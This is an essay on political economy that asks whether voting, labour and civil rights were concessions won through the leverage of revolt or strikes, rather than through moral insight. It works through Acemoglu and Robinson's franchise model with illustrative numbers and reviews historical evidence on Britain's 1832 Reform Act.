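# Rights as Concessions to Bargaining Power, and Whether They Would Survive AI

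## What it means to say that rights were conceded

Many historians and economists explain the spread of the vote, labour rights and personal freedom as a series of bargains. On their account, people who lacked these rights got them because they could revolt, strike or withhold something the powerful needed, and the powerful gave way because refusing would have been worse for them. The idea is much older than the scholarship. Frederick Douglass, a leading American abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, said in his speech *West India Emancipation* at Canandaigua, New York, on 3 August 1857 that "Power concedes nothing without a demand." He argued that people will go on suffering injustice until they resist it "with either words or blows, or with both". The competing moral-insight account holds that rights spread because people came to believe that exclusion was wrong. Which account is closer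 to the truth affects what we should expect to happen to a right once its holders can no longer press for it.

Douglass himself thought that conscience and fear together brought about abolition. The editors of his papers, who print the speech as *The Significance of Emancipation in the West Indies*, describe a largely black crowd of over a thousand, gathered to mark the end of slavery in the British West Indies. His friend James McCune Smith, a physician, had objected to such celebrations because he thought black Americans should do something of their own worth celebrating and stop honouring the deeds of a race that despised them. Douglass replied that the British government's motive was "mainly a philanthropic one", but that the slaves had earned a share of the credit by rebelling. He argued that William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against slavery in Parliament, had shown that slavery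 was wrong, while the rebels had shown that it was dangerous.

Douglass's "demand" is also broad. He allowed that the struggle might be moral, physical or both, so a sermon or a petition would count. His claim is therefore weaker than the claim that rights go to whoever can hurt those who refuse. The historian Ellen DuBois similarly writes in *Woman Suffrage and the Left* that, in the overwhelming number of cases, a women's movement had demanded the vote before any government "granted" it. This rebuts the idea that governments gave women the vote unprompted, but it leaves open whether the movements could have hurt anyone who refused.

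### The terms of the bargain

A right, here, is a claim that law or settled practice recognises and that its holder can get courts or officials to enforce. People also use the word in a deeper sense. The Keywords Project's *Rights* says that broad statements of rights appear to many to promise an entitlement more profound than anything a particular social order has constructed. An enslaved woman in Jamaica in 1830 may well have had a right to freedom in that sense, though she had none in law. The history of concessions concerns legal rights, so even if Parliament freed her out of fear, its motive has no bearing on whether she had been entitled to freedom all along.

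An excluded group consists of people who live under a political or legal order but lack the rights of its full members. The elite are those who hold political power and can decide whether to extend or withdraw rights; the term is neutral. Membership changes over time. French workmen were an excluded group until they got the vote in 1848, and French women remained one for almost a century afterwards.

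Leverage is the ability to harm others, or to withhold a benefit from them, unless they give something in return. If a tenant tells his landlord he will break her windows unless she mends the heating, he is using threat leverage, which comes from the ability to do harm. If he says he will move out, and she would struggle to replace him, he is using withdrawal leverage, which comes from being needed. A guard at the door would remove his threat leverage but not his withdrawal leverage, and a queue of other applicants would do the reverse.

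In politics the threats are riot and revolt, and the withdrawals are strikes, flight and refusal to serve. Revolutionary France is an early example of pressure by withdrawal. In *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1995) describes how the constitution of autumn 1792 ended the distinction between "active" citizens, who were substantial taxpayers and could vote, and "passive" ones, who could not. It did so mainly on the ground that men liable for military service should help elect the government for which they risked their lives. The government needed these men, and they were able to refuse. Its call for troops in March 1793 set off widespread resistance. Tilly argues that citizenship grew out of a long series of such negotiations between rulers and resistant populations, rather than being deduced from a principle.

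A concession is a right that the elite grant because they expect to lose more by refusing it than by granting it. The threat of an uprising can be enough. Suppose a ruling class puts the chance of a successful revolt at one in ten and expects to lose everything if it happens. Judging by expected losses alone, it should be willing to give up as much as a tenth of what it has to remove the danger. So a peaceful reform is not in itself evidence of goodwill.

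### Three explanations

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson made the best-known modern argument that rights were conceded under pressure. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they hold that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution, citing Britain, France, Germany and Sweden in particular. Their argument concerns threats, but rights won through the power to withdraw cooperation were also conceded under pressure.

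An elite may also extend the vote because it expects to benefit, rather than because it is forced to or moved by conscience. A party may expect new voters to support it, or a middle class that holds power only some of the time may enfranchise workers to improve its chances in later contests. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) offer an explanation of this kind in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* They accept that a latent threat of violence helped bring about reform in Britain, but doubt that it was serious enough "by itself" to persuade the elite. If it was, they note, the extensions were "voluntary only in appearance".

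Another explanation is moral insight, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the Enlightenment view. On this view, the elite's values changed, and they could no longer see a society that left most people unrepresented as just.

Much of the literature, including Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), asks whether excluded groups conquered the vote or incumbents granted it voluntarily. But a politician can voluntarily give women the vote either because he thinks justice requires it or because he expects to win their votes, and only the first motive shows moral progress. Scholars also explain the same reform differently. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to a change in social values, whereas Przeworski concludes from worldwide data that parties treated women's votes as an instrument of electoral competition.

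Some cases fit none of the three. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, classifies 28 percent of the countries that gave women the vote as cases where a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform. The local elite in those countries did not make the decision, whatever the outside power's motives.

### How to tell them apart

The explanations differ over what would have happened in two alternative histories of a reform. In one, the excluded group has no leverage, but the elite's beliefs change as they did. In the other, the group has leverage, but the elite's beliefs never change. If the right would have arrived with leverage alone but not with changed beliefs alone, it was a concession. If the reverse is true, it came from moral insight. If it would have arrived in neither history, both causes were necessary, which is roughly what Douglass thought about the West Indies.

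The cause is hard to identify when a right would still have been granted with only the pressure removed, and also with only the change of belief removed. Perhaps either cause was sufficient, or perhaps neither mattered and the elite were pursuing their own advantage throughout. Telling these apart requires asking whether the right would have been granted with both removed.

Nobody can run these histories, so researchers look for indirect evidence, such as the timing of reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the writings of Rousseau and Paine had circulated widely in Europe by the early decades of the nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany democratised long after France and Britain. If the ideas were the cause, it is hard to explain why they took so much longer to persuade some elites than others. Industrialisation, inequality and unrest fit the dates better. This is decent evidence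 against a simple moral-insight account, in which ideas arrive and reform follows. It is weaker evidence against a version in which conviction spreads slowly through churches, newspapers and parties, at a pace that differs from country to country.

Another substitute is to find something that changes the pressure but not the beliefs. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen 2014) uses revolutions in neighbouring countries between 1820 and 1938. It assumes that an uprising across the border makes a government more afraid of its own poor without changing its views on how it should treat them. The results are consistent with the threat explanation. However, revolutions also spread ideas through pamphlets and exiles, so they may change beliefs too.

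A harder problem is that pressure and belief also affect each other. Douglass argued that the slaves' known discontent helped form the British public opinion that ended slavery, so without the revolts there might also have been less moral opposition to it. Bateman, in *Redefining the Nation*, considers the objection that new ideas about which working men were "respectable" enough to belong to the nation played no causal part in British suffrage reform, and merely reflected shifts in political strength and advantage. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written for the prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, reports strong evidence that democratic reforms are more likely after large-scale popular mobilisation. But mass movements both frighten and persuade people, so even good statistical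 evidence of this kind can leave open whether pressure or belief brought about the reforms.

Reformers' public statements are unreliable evidence of why rights were conceded. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced electoral reform to the British Parliament in 1831, said that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson quote him in support of their thesis, and an earlier abstract of *Conquered or Granted?* lists the "explicit statements of the protagonists" among its evidence. But Grey was addressing a parliament of property owners, and a speaker in that position will warn of danger whatever his own reasons are. Wilberforce, whom Douglass describes as a man of peace and a model of piety, warned the government of the danger of keeping slavery. Statements can also be biased in the opposite direction, because a frightened government has good reason to present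 its concessions as generosity, so that the next group does not learn that riots work.

Leaders of excluded groups have their own reasons to exaggerate. Emmeline Pankhurst, who led the militant wing of the British campaign for women's votes, declared that Parliament "never grants reform unless it is terrorised". Acemoglu and Robinson, who quote her, do not think her movement posed a serious threat of revolution. Such speeches do show which arguments the speaker expected to persuade the audience. Grey evidently thought that fear of revolution would move members of Parliament, even if it did not move him.

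### Material support, civil liberty and political power

"Rights" can mean several things, and the elite may yield one while keeping the others. The British sociologist T. H. Marshall (1950), in *Citizenship and Social Class*, divided citizenship into civil, political and social elements:

- The civil element covers liberty of the person, freedom of speech and faith, the right to own property and make contracts, and the right to justice. The courts are its main institution.
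- The political element is the right to share in political power, as a voter or as a member of an elected body.
- The social element runs from a modicum of economic welfare up to a full share in the life of a civilised society. Schools and social services deliver it.

Marshall argued that in medieval society a person's status determined their civil, political and social rights together. Later the institutions behind these rights separated, and each kind developed at its own pace. He thought that the three had reached the same level in Britain only in the months before his February 1949 lecture.

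Different rights were sometimes conceded many years apart. Virtually everyone in France gained access to state courts with the Revolution, Tilly notes, but women did not vote until the 1940s. Imperial Germany, as Acemoglu and Robinson describe it, set up a welfare state when its parliament could not appoint ministers. (Przeworski, citing the economic historian Peter Lindert, objects that Bismarck's insurance programmes redistributed very little.) German workers therefore received some material support from a government that they could not dismiss and that could later withdraw it. Economists use the term "commitment problem" for the difficulty of believing a promise when the promiser will later have reason to break it.

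The distinction also shows whom bargaining leaves out. In *The Political Economy of Liberal Democracy*, Mukand and Rodrik (2019) separate property rights, which the elite chiefly care about, from political rights, which the majority want, and civil rights, meaning equal treatment by the state for all groups. They argue that settlements between an elite and a majority generally fail to produce civil rights. The reason, they wrote in the 2015 working paper, is that a minority has neither the resources nor the numbers to offer anything in the bargaining. We would expect this result if rights are concessions.

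### The main episodes

These are the events to which the competing explanations chiefly apply.

- Votes for men in Britain: Parliament widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918.
- Votes for women: Wyoming Territory in 1869, New Zealand in 1893, Britain in 1918 for many women over 30 and in 1928 on the same terms as men, the United States in 1920.
- Slavery: Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. Slavery legally ended in its West Indian colonies on 1 August 1834, although, as the editors of Douglass's papers point out, an apprenticeship system bound most of the former slaves until 1838. The United States followed in 1865 and Brazil in 1888.
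- Serfdom: Prussia began to abolish it in 1807, and Russia freed its serfs in 1861.
- Labour law: Britain gave trade unions legal standing in 1871, France legalised them in 1884, and the United States guaranteed most private-sector workers the right to organise and bargain collectively in 1935.

### Why the explanation matters

If leverage produced a right, the right may lapse when the leverage goes. Keucheyan applies this reasoning to the present in *Universal suffrage, a still unfinished conquest*, which takes from Przeworski the conclusion that the poor conquered their political rights, and then attributes the current "withering of democracy" to the drying up of the struggles that won them. This inference needs a separate argument, because what keeps a right in place may differ from what established it. Courts, parties and habits grow up around a right, and taking it back brings difficulties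 that withholding it never did. Acemoglu and Robinson's model cannot settle whether a right would outlast the leverage that won it, because they assume that nobody can rescind the vote once it has been extended. They add that coups do happen, but that excluding people who already have votes and parties is relatively costly.

The reason rights expanded also affects whether we should expect moral concern to keep widening as people reflect. The episodes above support that expectation only to the extent that reflection caused them. If poorer men got the vote because crowded industrial towns had made them dangerous, or because armies had come to need them, that gives little reason to expect the same for a group that nobody fears or needs. Values may still improve, and people may come to believe in an arrangement they first accepted out of fear, but concessions are weaker evidence that values improve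 by themselves.

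## Why a threatened elite would give votes and not only money

Fear of revolt explains why an elite would make concessions, but not why it would give poorer people the vote. Cheap bread or a pension would cost the elite less and leave it in control of the government. Once poorer people have a majority of the votes, they can set taxes themselves for as long as they keep that majority. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because nobody would have believed a promise of future money.

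Suppose farmhands threaten to strike on the eve of the harvest. The farmer can pay them a bonus now. He can also promise good wages through the winter, but in January he will have no crop at risk and no reason to pay, and the farmhands already know this. This is a commitment problem. If the bonus is too small to buy off the strike, he has to offer something he cannot take back in January, such as a share in the farm.

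The vote is the political equivalent of the share in the farm. In the lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) describes the vote as a way to turn de facto power into de jure power. De facto power comes from numbers, weapons, wealth or organisation, regardless of the law, and a crowd loses most of it after dispersing. Law and institutions assign de jure power, which usually lasts longer. On this account, the poor insist on the vote because they expect to lose their leverage.

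### The model

The 2000 paper presents the argument as a game between the elite and the poor, who are the majority. Everyone earns income from their own capital, which stands for skills, equipment and land. Each class acts as a single player, which sets aside the problem that each poor person might leave the dangerous work of revolt to others. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by supposing that rebels can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who stays at home.

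Each period runs as follows:

1. Everyone learns whether the period is dangerous or quiet. It is dangerous with probability q, whatever happened before.
2. The elite decide whether to extend the vote. If they do not, they set the tax rate.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and do not revolt, they set the tax rate.
4. People put their capital to use and receive their incomes.

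A tax takes the same share of everyone's income, and the government pays the proceeds out equally, so taxation moves money from rich to poor. This redistribution is limited because people can move their capital into home production, which the government cannot tax. A unit of capital earns A in the market and a smaller amount, B, in home production. If the tax rate exceeds (A − B)/A, everyone earns more from home production and the government collects nothing.

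A revolt always succeeds. In a dangerous period a share µ of the country's capital survives the fighting, the poor own it from then on, and the elite lose everything. In a quiet period nothing would survive, so nobody revolts. The poor therefore compare three prospects, where H is average capital per person, h is a poor person's own capital and λ is the poor's share of the population:

- Revolt brings each of them µAH/λ in every period.
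- Democracy brings Bh + (A − B)H in every period, because a poor majority always chooses the highest workable tax.
- Elite rule with transfers brings at most the democratic income in dangerous periods, and only the untaxed income Ah in quiet ones.

The elite stop the transfers in quiet periods because they then have nothing to fear. The model includes only strategies that depend on present circumstances, so the poor do not punish the elite for past broken promises. Economists call the outcome a Markov perfect equilibrium.

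Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor prefer democracy to revolt, and revolt to a single period of transfers. Transfers are worth more to the poor when q, the frequency of the threat of revolt, is higher, because the elite will have to pay again each time the threat returns. At a critical frequency, q*, the most generous transfers are worth exactly as much to the poor as revolt. In Proposition 1 of the paper, the elite buy off the poor if q is above q*, and extend the vote if it is below.

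### An illustration

The numbers here are made up for illustration. Let A be 1 and B be 0.6, so the highest workable tax is 40 percent. Poor people make up 80 percent of the population and have 1 unit of capital each. Rich people have 11 each, so the average is 3. A unit of income in the next period is worth 0.9 units now, and 40 percent of the capital survives a revolt.

After a revolt, 1.2 units of capital remain per head of the original population. The poor divide this among themselves, so each gets 1.5. Under democracy, a poor person keeps 0.6 units of their own income and receives 1.2 from the government, for a total of 1.8. A rich person keeps 6.6 and receives the same 1.2.

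| Outcome | Poor person's income per period | Rich person's income per period |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rule without transfers | 1 | 11 |
| Revolt | 1.5 | 0 |
| Democracy | 1.8 | 7.8 |

Under elite rule with the largest possible transfers, a poor person gets 1.8 in dangerous periods and 1 in quiet ones. The value of this offer to someone deciding whether to revolt today depends on the share of the discounted future that consists of dangerous periods. Counting the present one, that share is 1 − 0.9(1 − q). The offer is therefore worth the same as a steady income of 1 + 0.8 × [1 − 0.9(1 − q)], or 1.08 + 0.72q. This equals the 1.5 from revolt when q is about 0.58, which is the value of q*.

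If one period in four is dangerous, the offer is worth 1.26 and the poor would rather revolt. According to the original result, the elite must then give them the vote. If three in four are dangerous, the offer is worth up to 1.62, which is more than enough to prevent revolt. A tax of about 32 percent in dangerous periods and no tax in quiet ones is sufficient.

### Why a rare threat wins the vote

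Surprisingly, the elite gives votes to people who can threaten it only occasionally, and money without votes to people who can threaten it at almost any time. People who can always renew their threat can rely on continued payments, so they have less need to control the government. People with a brief opportunity need something that will outlast it. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the vote.

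The rich in the example would be better off if people could trust them. A permanent tax of 25 percent would leave each rich person with 9 and give each poor person 1.5, as much as a revolt would. But if threats are rare, nobody believes that the rich would keep paying the tax, so the rich have to concede democracy, which leaves each of them with 7.8 and gives each poor person 1.8.

Inequality also affects the result. If each rich person had 5 units of capital instead of 11, revolt would bring a poor person only 0.9, less than the 1 they already have, so the elite would not need to concede anything. If each rich person had 16, q* would rise to about 0.81, so the elite would extend the vote even if threats were fairly frequent. In the original example, if half the capital survived a revolt, revolt would be worth 1.875 to a poor person, and even democracy would not prevent it.

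Angeles (2008), in *Democratization as a cost-saving device*, doubts that the threat from the poor fluctuated as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory requires. Europe's working classes became steadily better organised from the mid-nineteenth century, and the average vote for left-wing parties rose from 4.7 percent in the early 1880s to 33 percent in the 1940s. Angeles thinks this growing strength persuaded elites to extend the vote, and finds it "disturbing" that under the theory a permanently powerful poor would never get democracy. The theory also requires the poor to foresee, at the height of their power, that they will lose it.

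Angeles's own model drops the fluctuations and makes threats costly. People who march and strike lose wages, and they must do it again each period to keep their transfers, whereas voting costs them nothing. The elite still prefer to offer money, but sometimes no offer is generous enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, this happens when a revolt would cost the poor less than nine times as much as a threat. Angeles can therefore explain why a strong and lasting movement would win the vote. But even if organisation grows steadily, wars and depressions can make a movement much more threatening for a year or two. Germany, for example, made its fullest move to democracy in 1918–19, after its armies had collapsed.

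Both theories assume that the elite feared revolt. Whether it did is a historical question, and Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpret the statements by Earl Grey they cite as evidence.

### Reputation and repression

The elite may also be able to avoid giving the vote by building a reputation for keeping promises. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson let the poor remember broken promises and punish them. In that version, the elite pay some transfers even in quiet periods, because if they stopped, the poor would revolt at the next dangerous moment unless they got the vote. This threat makes the elite's promises partly believable.

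In the example, the elite can now keep power by paying transfers whenever q is above about 0.15, instead of 0.58. If roughly one period in six is dangerous, they can tax at 40 percent in dangerous periods and about 20 percent in quiet ones, and both sides will accept this. Acemoglu and Robinson are right that the general result survives, since the vote is still the only way out when threats are rare enough. But how rare they must be depends heavily on whether the poor can act together on a grievance that may be many years old.

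The elite may also use force. Acemoglu adds repression to the model, assuming that it always prevents revolt but destroys some share of everyone's income in the period when the elite use it. He concludes that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. In a very equal society the poor have no reason to revolt, and in a very unequal one democracy would cost the rich so much that they prefer repression.

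This choice also depends on how often threats occur. An elite that represses loses income only in dangerous periods, whereas under democracy it pays taxes in every period. If one period in four is dangerous, the rich in the example prefer repression unless it destroys about 90 percent of income each time. If one period in ten is dangerous, they prefer it even if it destroys all of that period's income. This is a difficulty for the theory, because when threats are rare enough to make promises of money worthless, repression also takes less of the elite's income over time. In such cases, the vote is the elite's best choice only if they think that repression might fail, or that its damage would last well beyond the fighting.

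### The correction

Acemoglu and Robinson later circulated a correction, which Robinson posted as a working paper in 2018. The original Proposition 1 states that the elite always extend the vote when q is below q*. In the version Acemoglu now teaches, this is true only when threats are rarer still. In a middle range, the elite extend the vote with some probability, and revolutions sometimes happen.

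The original reasoning compared revolt with a future in which the elite pay transfers and never give the vote. If the poor instead expect to get the vote the next time danger returns, waiting is worth more to them. In the example, where one period in four is dangerous, the largest transfer now plus the vote in the next dangerous period is worth 1.63 to a poor person, compared with 1.5 from revolt. The poor would accept the transfer and wait, so the elite need not give the vote yet. The same reasoning applies in the next dangerous period, so the elite can put it off again. But if the elite always put it off, the poor have nothing to wait for and should revolt.

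Neither certain reform nor certain delay is stable, so both sides must be somewhat unpredictable. If one period in four is dangerous, the elite extend the vote in each dangerous period with a probability of about 36 percent, and otherwise offer the largest transfer. When they offer only money, the poor revolt about 8 percent of the time. In the long run, the country gets the vote in roughly seven cases out of eight and a revolution in the other. Extension is certain only when q, the chance that a period is dangerous, is below about 0.12.

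The corrected model supports a weaker claim than the original. An elite is still more likely to give votes when threats are rare and money when they are frequent. Between those extremes, it may delay for several crises, and revolutions can happen even when both sides understand the situation perfectly. This arguably fits the history better, since governments often refused reform in one crisis and conceded it in a later one. It also makes the theory harder to test, because a given level of threat no longer leads to a single outcome.

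The vote is also all or nothing in the 2000 model, where a partial extension would not help because new voters who remained a minority could not guarantee any future transfers. However, Britain's 1832 reform increased the electorate to only 813,000 and left some 23 million people without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual extensions.

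In *Democratization as a Continuous Choice*, Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2020) respond to the correction by letting the elite choose how much power to give up. In the example, the poor wanted to wait because the vote was worth 1.8 to them, more than the 1.5 they could get by revolting. Now suppose the elite could share just enough power to guarantee the poor a 25 percent tax permanently, perhaps by giving them a fixed number of seats in parliament. That would be worth exactly 1.5, so the prospect of getting it later would no longer make waiting better than revolt. The elite would then have to share power at the first dangerous moment whenever q was below the original threshold of 0.58.

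### If the elite can take the vote back

These calculations assume that the vote is permanent. Suppose the elite could abolish it in the next quiet period without losing anything. A poor person would then get 1.8 while the danger lasted and 1 afterwards, so the vote would be worth 1.08 + 0.72q, the same as transfers. If threats were rare, the poor would still revolt. The vote solves the commitment problem only if it has a substantial reversal cost, meaning that the elite would lose a good deal by taking it back.

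Suppose that the poor in the example have won the vote and then permanently lose the ability to revolt. A rich person has an income of 7.8 under democracy and would have 11 without it. The rich therefore gain from ending democracy unless the cost is a permanent loss of more than 3.2/11, or about 29 percent, of that higher income. A temporary disruption would deter them only if it cost them nearly three periods' worth of their entire income.

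The loss needed to deter the rich from overturning democracy depends on how much democracy takes from them. If it took only 5 percent of their income, democracy would be safe as long as overturning it would permanently lose them just over 5 percent. So, other things being equal, a right that costs the elite little is safer than one that costs them a lot, even if the same revolt won both.

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops the assumption that democracy is permanent and lets the elite mount coups. The danger now comes from recessions, which happen with a fixed probability. Revolts and coups both destroy part of that period's income, so less is lost when income is low. A coup always succeeds and puts the elite back in power.

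The poor now have a commitment problem too. They set the tax rate before the elite decide whether to mount a coup, so they can lower taxes in a recession to prevent one. But the elite know that once the recession ends and they can no longer gain from a coup, the poor will raise taxes again. Both sides might prefer a lasting compromise with moderate taxes, but neither can credibly promise to keep to it.

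The model has four possible outcomes, depending on how much revolts and coups destroy:

- If revolts destroy a lot, the elite keep power by paying transfers during recessions and never extend the vote.
- If revolts destroy less and coups destroy a lot, the elite extend the vote in the first recession and democracy lasts. The poor set whatever tax they like.
- If coups destroy somewhat less, democracy still lasts, but the poor have to cut taxes in every recession.
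- If coups destroy very little, even a tax of zero will not prevent one. The elite extend the vote in one recession and take power back in a later one, and the cycle repeats.

Argentina is Acemoglu and Robinson's example of a country that moves back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. Universal male suffrage took effect there in 1912, coups followed in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and democracy returned in 1946, 1973 and 1983. In their model, unequal countries are the most likely to have such cycles. Inequality can help the poor win the vote by making revolt more attractive to them, but it also leads them to vote for higher taxes, which makes coups more attractive to the rich.

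Acemoglu and Robinson consider some ways to break the cycle. A constitution that caps taxes would reassure the rich if they expected it to last, but a later majority might amend it. Land reform and education could make the country more equal and reduce the demand for high taxes. But if a government announces land reform long before it can carry it out, landowners may stage a coup first. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973 as coups that land reform helped to provoke.

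Even in this model, the poor's ability to revolt helps protect democracy. If the elite take power in a coup, they can expect another recession, and with it another threat of revolt that may force them to extend the vote again. A coup therefore lowers their taxes only for a time. If the poor lost the ability to revolt, the same coup would lower the elite's taxes permanently, at no greater cost. A democracy that had been safe from coups might then become vulnerable to one, even if its constitution had not changed. The model leaves out the courts, parties and habits that also make reversal harder.

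The elite may also leave the vote in place and work around it. Acemoglu describes a later model, published with Robinson in 2008, in which landowners can spend money on de facto power, for instance through lobbying, to get arrangements that keep labour cheap by coercion. Democracy gives ordinary citizens an advantage, and the landowners respond by spending more. In the basic version they spend just enough to cancel the advantage, so coercive arrangements are as likely with the vote as without it. This result assumes that their money buys as much influence under democracy as it did before. If democratic institutions limit what it can buy, coercive arrangements become less likely and democracy is more likely to survive.

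## Did fear of revolution win men the vote?

The Acemoglu–Robinson model begins with an elite that fears revolt, so to apply it to a real reform, historians have to show that the elite was afraid and that its fear changed what it did. Nobody can observe fear directly, and if a reform prevented a revolution, there is no revolution to study. Researchers therefore look for signs of fear in politicians' speeches, the votes of members of Parliament (MPs) from riotous districts, and the price of government bonds, though all of these can also change for other reasons.

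Much of this work concerns the British Reform Act of 1832. Before it, the rules for electing the House of Commons had hardly changed in nearly 200 years. The growing industrial cities of the north and the Midlands had no MPs of their own, while Dunwich, a medieval port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two MPs and about 33 voters. In "rotten boroughs" like it, a local landowner usually picked the MPs. The Act moved seats from such places to the cities and counties. In the towns it gave the vote to male householders who occupied property worth £10 a year, which let in part of the middle class and left out most workers.

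The reform came at a violent time. Between August 1830 and the following spring, farm labourers in southern England smashed threshing machines and set fire to farm property in the Swing riots. The Tory government fell in November 1830, and the Whigs, led by Earl Grey, took office promising reform. Their first bill passed its second reading, the vote on its general principle, by 302 to 301 in March 1831. After a defeat on a detail, Grey called an election, which the reformers won. The House of Lords rejected a second bill that October, and riots followed. The Lords passed a third in June 1832, after the king agreed to appoint enough new peers to outvote its opponents.

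### What Grey meant by "revolution"

Acemoglu and Robinson quote Grey's remark about preventing revolution together with a declaration that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, as if he had said both when he introduced the reform bill in 1831. Osborne found that the words come from two separate statements. Grey made the remark about revolution in the House of Lords on 22 November 1830, in his first speech as prime minister, before there was any bill. The remark about universal suffrage comes from a November 1831 article in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper. The article does not give the occasion, and the remark does not appear in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Lord John Russell, not Grey, introduced all three versions of the bill.

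Osborne also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant not an uprising but sweeping electoral change, including universal suffrage, which a modest reform would make unnecessary. In the same passage Grey said he wanted to satisfy public expectation without endangering the country's settled institutions. He added that anyone who rejected so moderate a reform must "expect revolution and not reform". *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh 2023) supports Osborne with a search of the parliamentary debates. It reports that speakers who used the word "revolution" in 1830–32 were always discussing how revolutionary the proposed changes were, and never the threat of an uprising.

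Osborne is probably right about the word. But Grey also told the Lords that Parliament had lost some of the people's confidence, and that it needed that confidence for the safety of the country and the preservation of the government. He was at least uneasy about unrest. Even on Osborne's reading, Grey was offering a small reform to head off demands for a larger one. That could still be a concession, though to public opinion rather than to an armed crowd.

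The *Poor Man's Guardian* took this view at the time, in an article comparing the government to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each. When they keep pestering him, he pays the five strongest and cleverest in full and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The five stand for the middle class and the fifteen for the workers. If this is what happened, the Act was a response to pressure from below, but it left most of the people applying that pressure without a vote.

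### The vote of March 1831

Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), use the 302–301 vote to compare three explanations: fear of revolution, peaceful public pressure, and the MPs' own interests. Party discipline was loose, so MPs had considerable freedom to vote as they liked. Aidt and Franck recorded violent unrest near each constituency, public meetings held there about reform, and petitions it sent to the Commons. They could also work out which MPs stood to benefit, because the bill listed the places that would lose or gain seats.

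After allowing for party, they find that peaceful agitation and petitions influenced how MPs voted. So did self-interest, especially for MPs from counties that would gain seats. Violent unrest had some influence when it happened in towns, but none that they could detect when it happened in the countryside. When they tested the explanations against each other, petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than urban violence. They estimate that the bill would have lost without these influences. But the bill passed by one vote, so violence could have been decisive by changing a couple of votes, even if it had little effect on most MPs.

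This method can detect fear only if it varied from place to place. Every MP had access to the same national news, and if the Swing riots had frightened them all equally, MPs from counties with riots would have voted no differently from the rest. So the lack of a rural effect is evidence against local fear, but not against fear throughout the governing class.

It is also unclear whether peaceful agitation worked by frightening MPs or by showing undecided ones how much people cared. Cox and colleagues found that constituencies with more Swing riots nearby sent no more petitions for reform than others. This suggests that the petitions came from people who wanted reform rather than from property owners frightened by the riots.

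### The election of 1831

An earlier paper by Aidt and Franck (2015) gives more support to the threat explanation. It examines the general election after the one-vote majority, when voters under the old rules chose the Parliament that would pass the Act. Each additional riot within 10 kilometres of a constituency raised the Whigs' share of its seats by 0.47 percentage points, relative to their past support there. The difference between a constituency with few riots nearby (the first quartile) and one with many (the third) was 5.2 points.

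Places with many riots might have favoured reform anyway, for instance because they were poor. Aidt and Franck therefore used the fact that the riots spread from village to village along existing roads, so a place's position on the road network affected how many riots it had. They assume that this position did not otherwise affect the change in the Whig vote. Aidt, Leon and colleagues summarise the result in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, writing that the reforming parties would not have won a majority without the Swing riots.

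One possible reason the rural riots affected the election, but not the Commons vote a few weeks earlier, is that the voters lived among the riots, while most MPs did not live in the places they represented. The results don't show what the voters wanted. They may have wanted to give the rioters' potential allies a stake in the system, or to elect a government that would put the riots down.

Cox and colleagues think the English gentry wanted the Swing riots put down. The gentry had long opposed professional police forces because they feared that the king would control them. Local landowners kept order at their own expense, and the riots made this much more costly. On this account, the Whigs removed the objection to a police force by bringing royal spending under Parliament's control in 1831 and reducing the influence of the king and allied peers over elections in 1832. In 1835 they gave taxpayers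 control of town councils and required the towns to set up police forces. Taxpayers got the vote for much the same reason that shareholders do, because people are more willing to contribute money if they can control how it is spent.

Three of their findings support this account:

- In November 1830, MPs from counties with more rioting were more likely to support the motion that brought down the Tory government, which had taken over three months to act against the rioters. The leader of the Tory rebels opposed parliamentary reform.
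- In a sample of 119 towns, those with Swing rioters arrested nearby spent about 35 percent more per head on their new police forces in 1837 and 1838.
- MPs from counties with more riots did not talk more about disorder when they debated reform. Biographers describe only five of the 86 county MPs as both fearing revolution and supporting reform.

The evidence on police budgets is the weakest of these. The main estimate is only marginally significant, and spending in 1837 is weak evidence of what voters wanted in 1831. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that police reform was not actively discussed in the 1831 election. The evidence from speeches is stronger, although frightened MPs may have thought it unwise to admit their fear in public.

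The two explanations are also compatible. A government could give the middle class the vote to separate it from the workers, then use middle-class taxes to police the workers. In that case the middle class had some withdrawal leverage, because the state needed its money, while the workers' threat leverage led the state to police them instead of giving them the vote.

### What investors feared

Bond prices are a better guide to nationwide alarm. *How Did Britain Democratize?* (Dasgupta and Ziblatt, 2015) studies the 3 percent consol, a British government bond that paid a fixed sum every year forever. When investors became less confident of being paid, the bond's price fell and its yield, the annual payment divided by the price, rose. Unlike politicians, investors had little reason to exaggerate or hide their fears, since they would lose money by doing so.

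The yield rose from 3.25 percent to 3.9 percent at the height of the reform crisis. If the whole increase came from fear that the government would soon stop paying altogether, investors put the chance of this at 1 − 3.25/3.9, or about one in six. The same calculation gives about 9 percent for the crisis before the 1867 Reform Act. The yield hardly moved around the 1884 Act.

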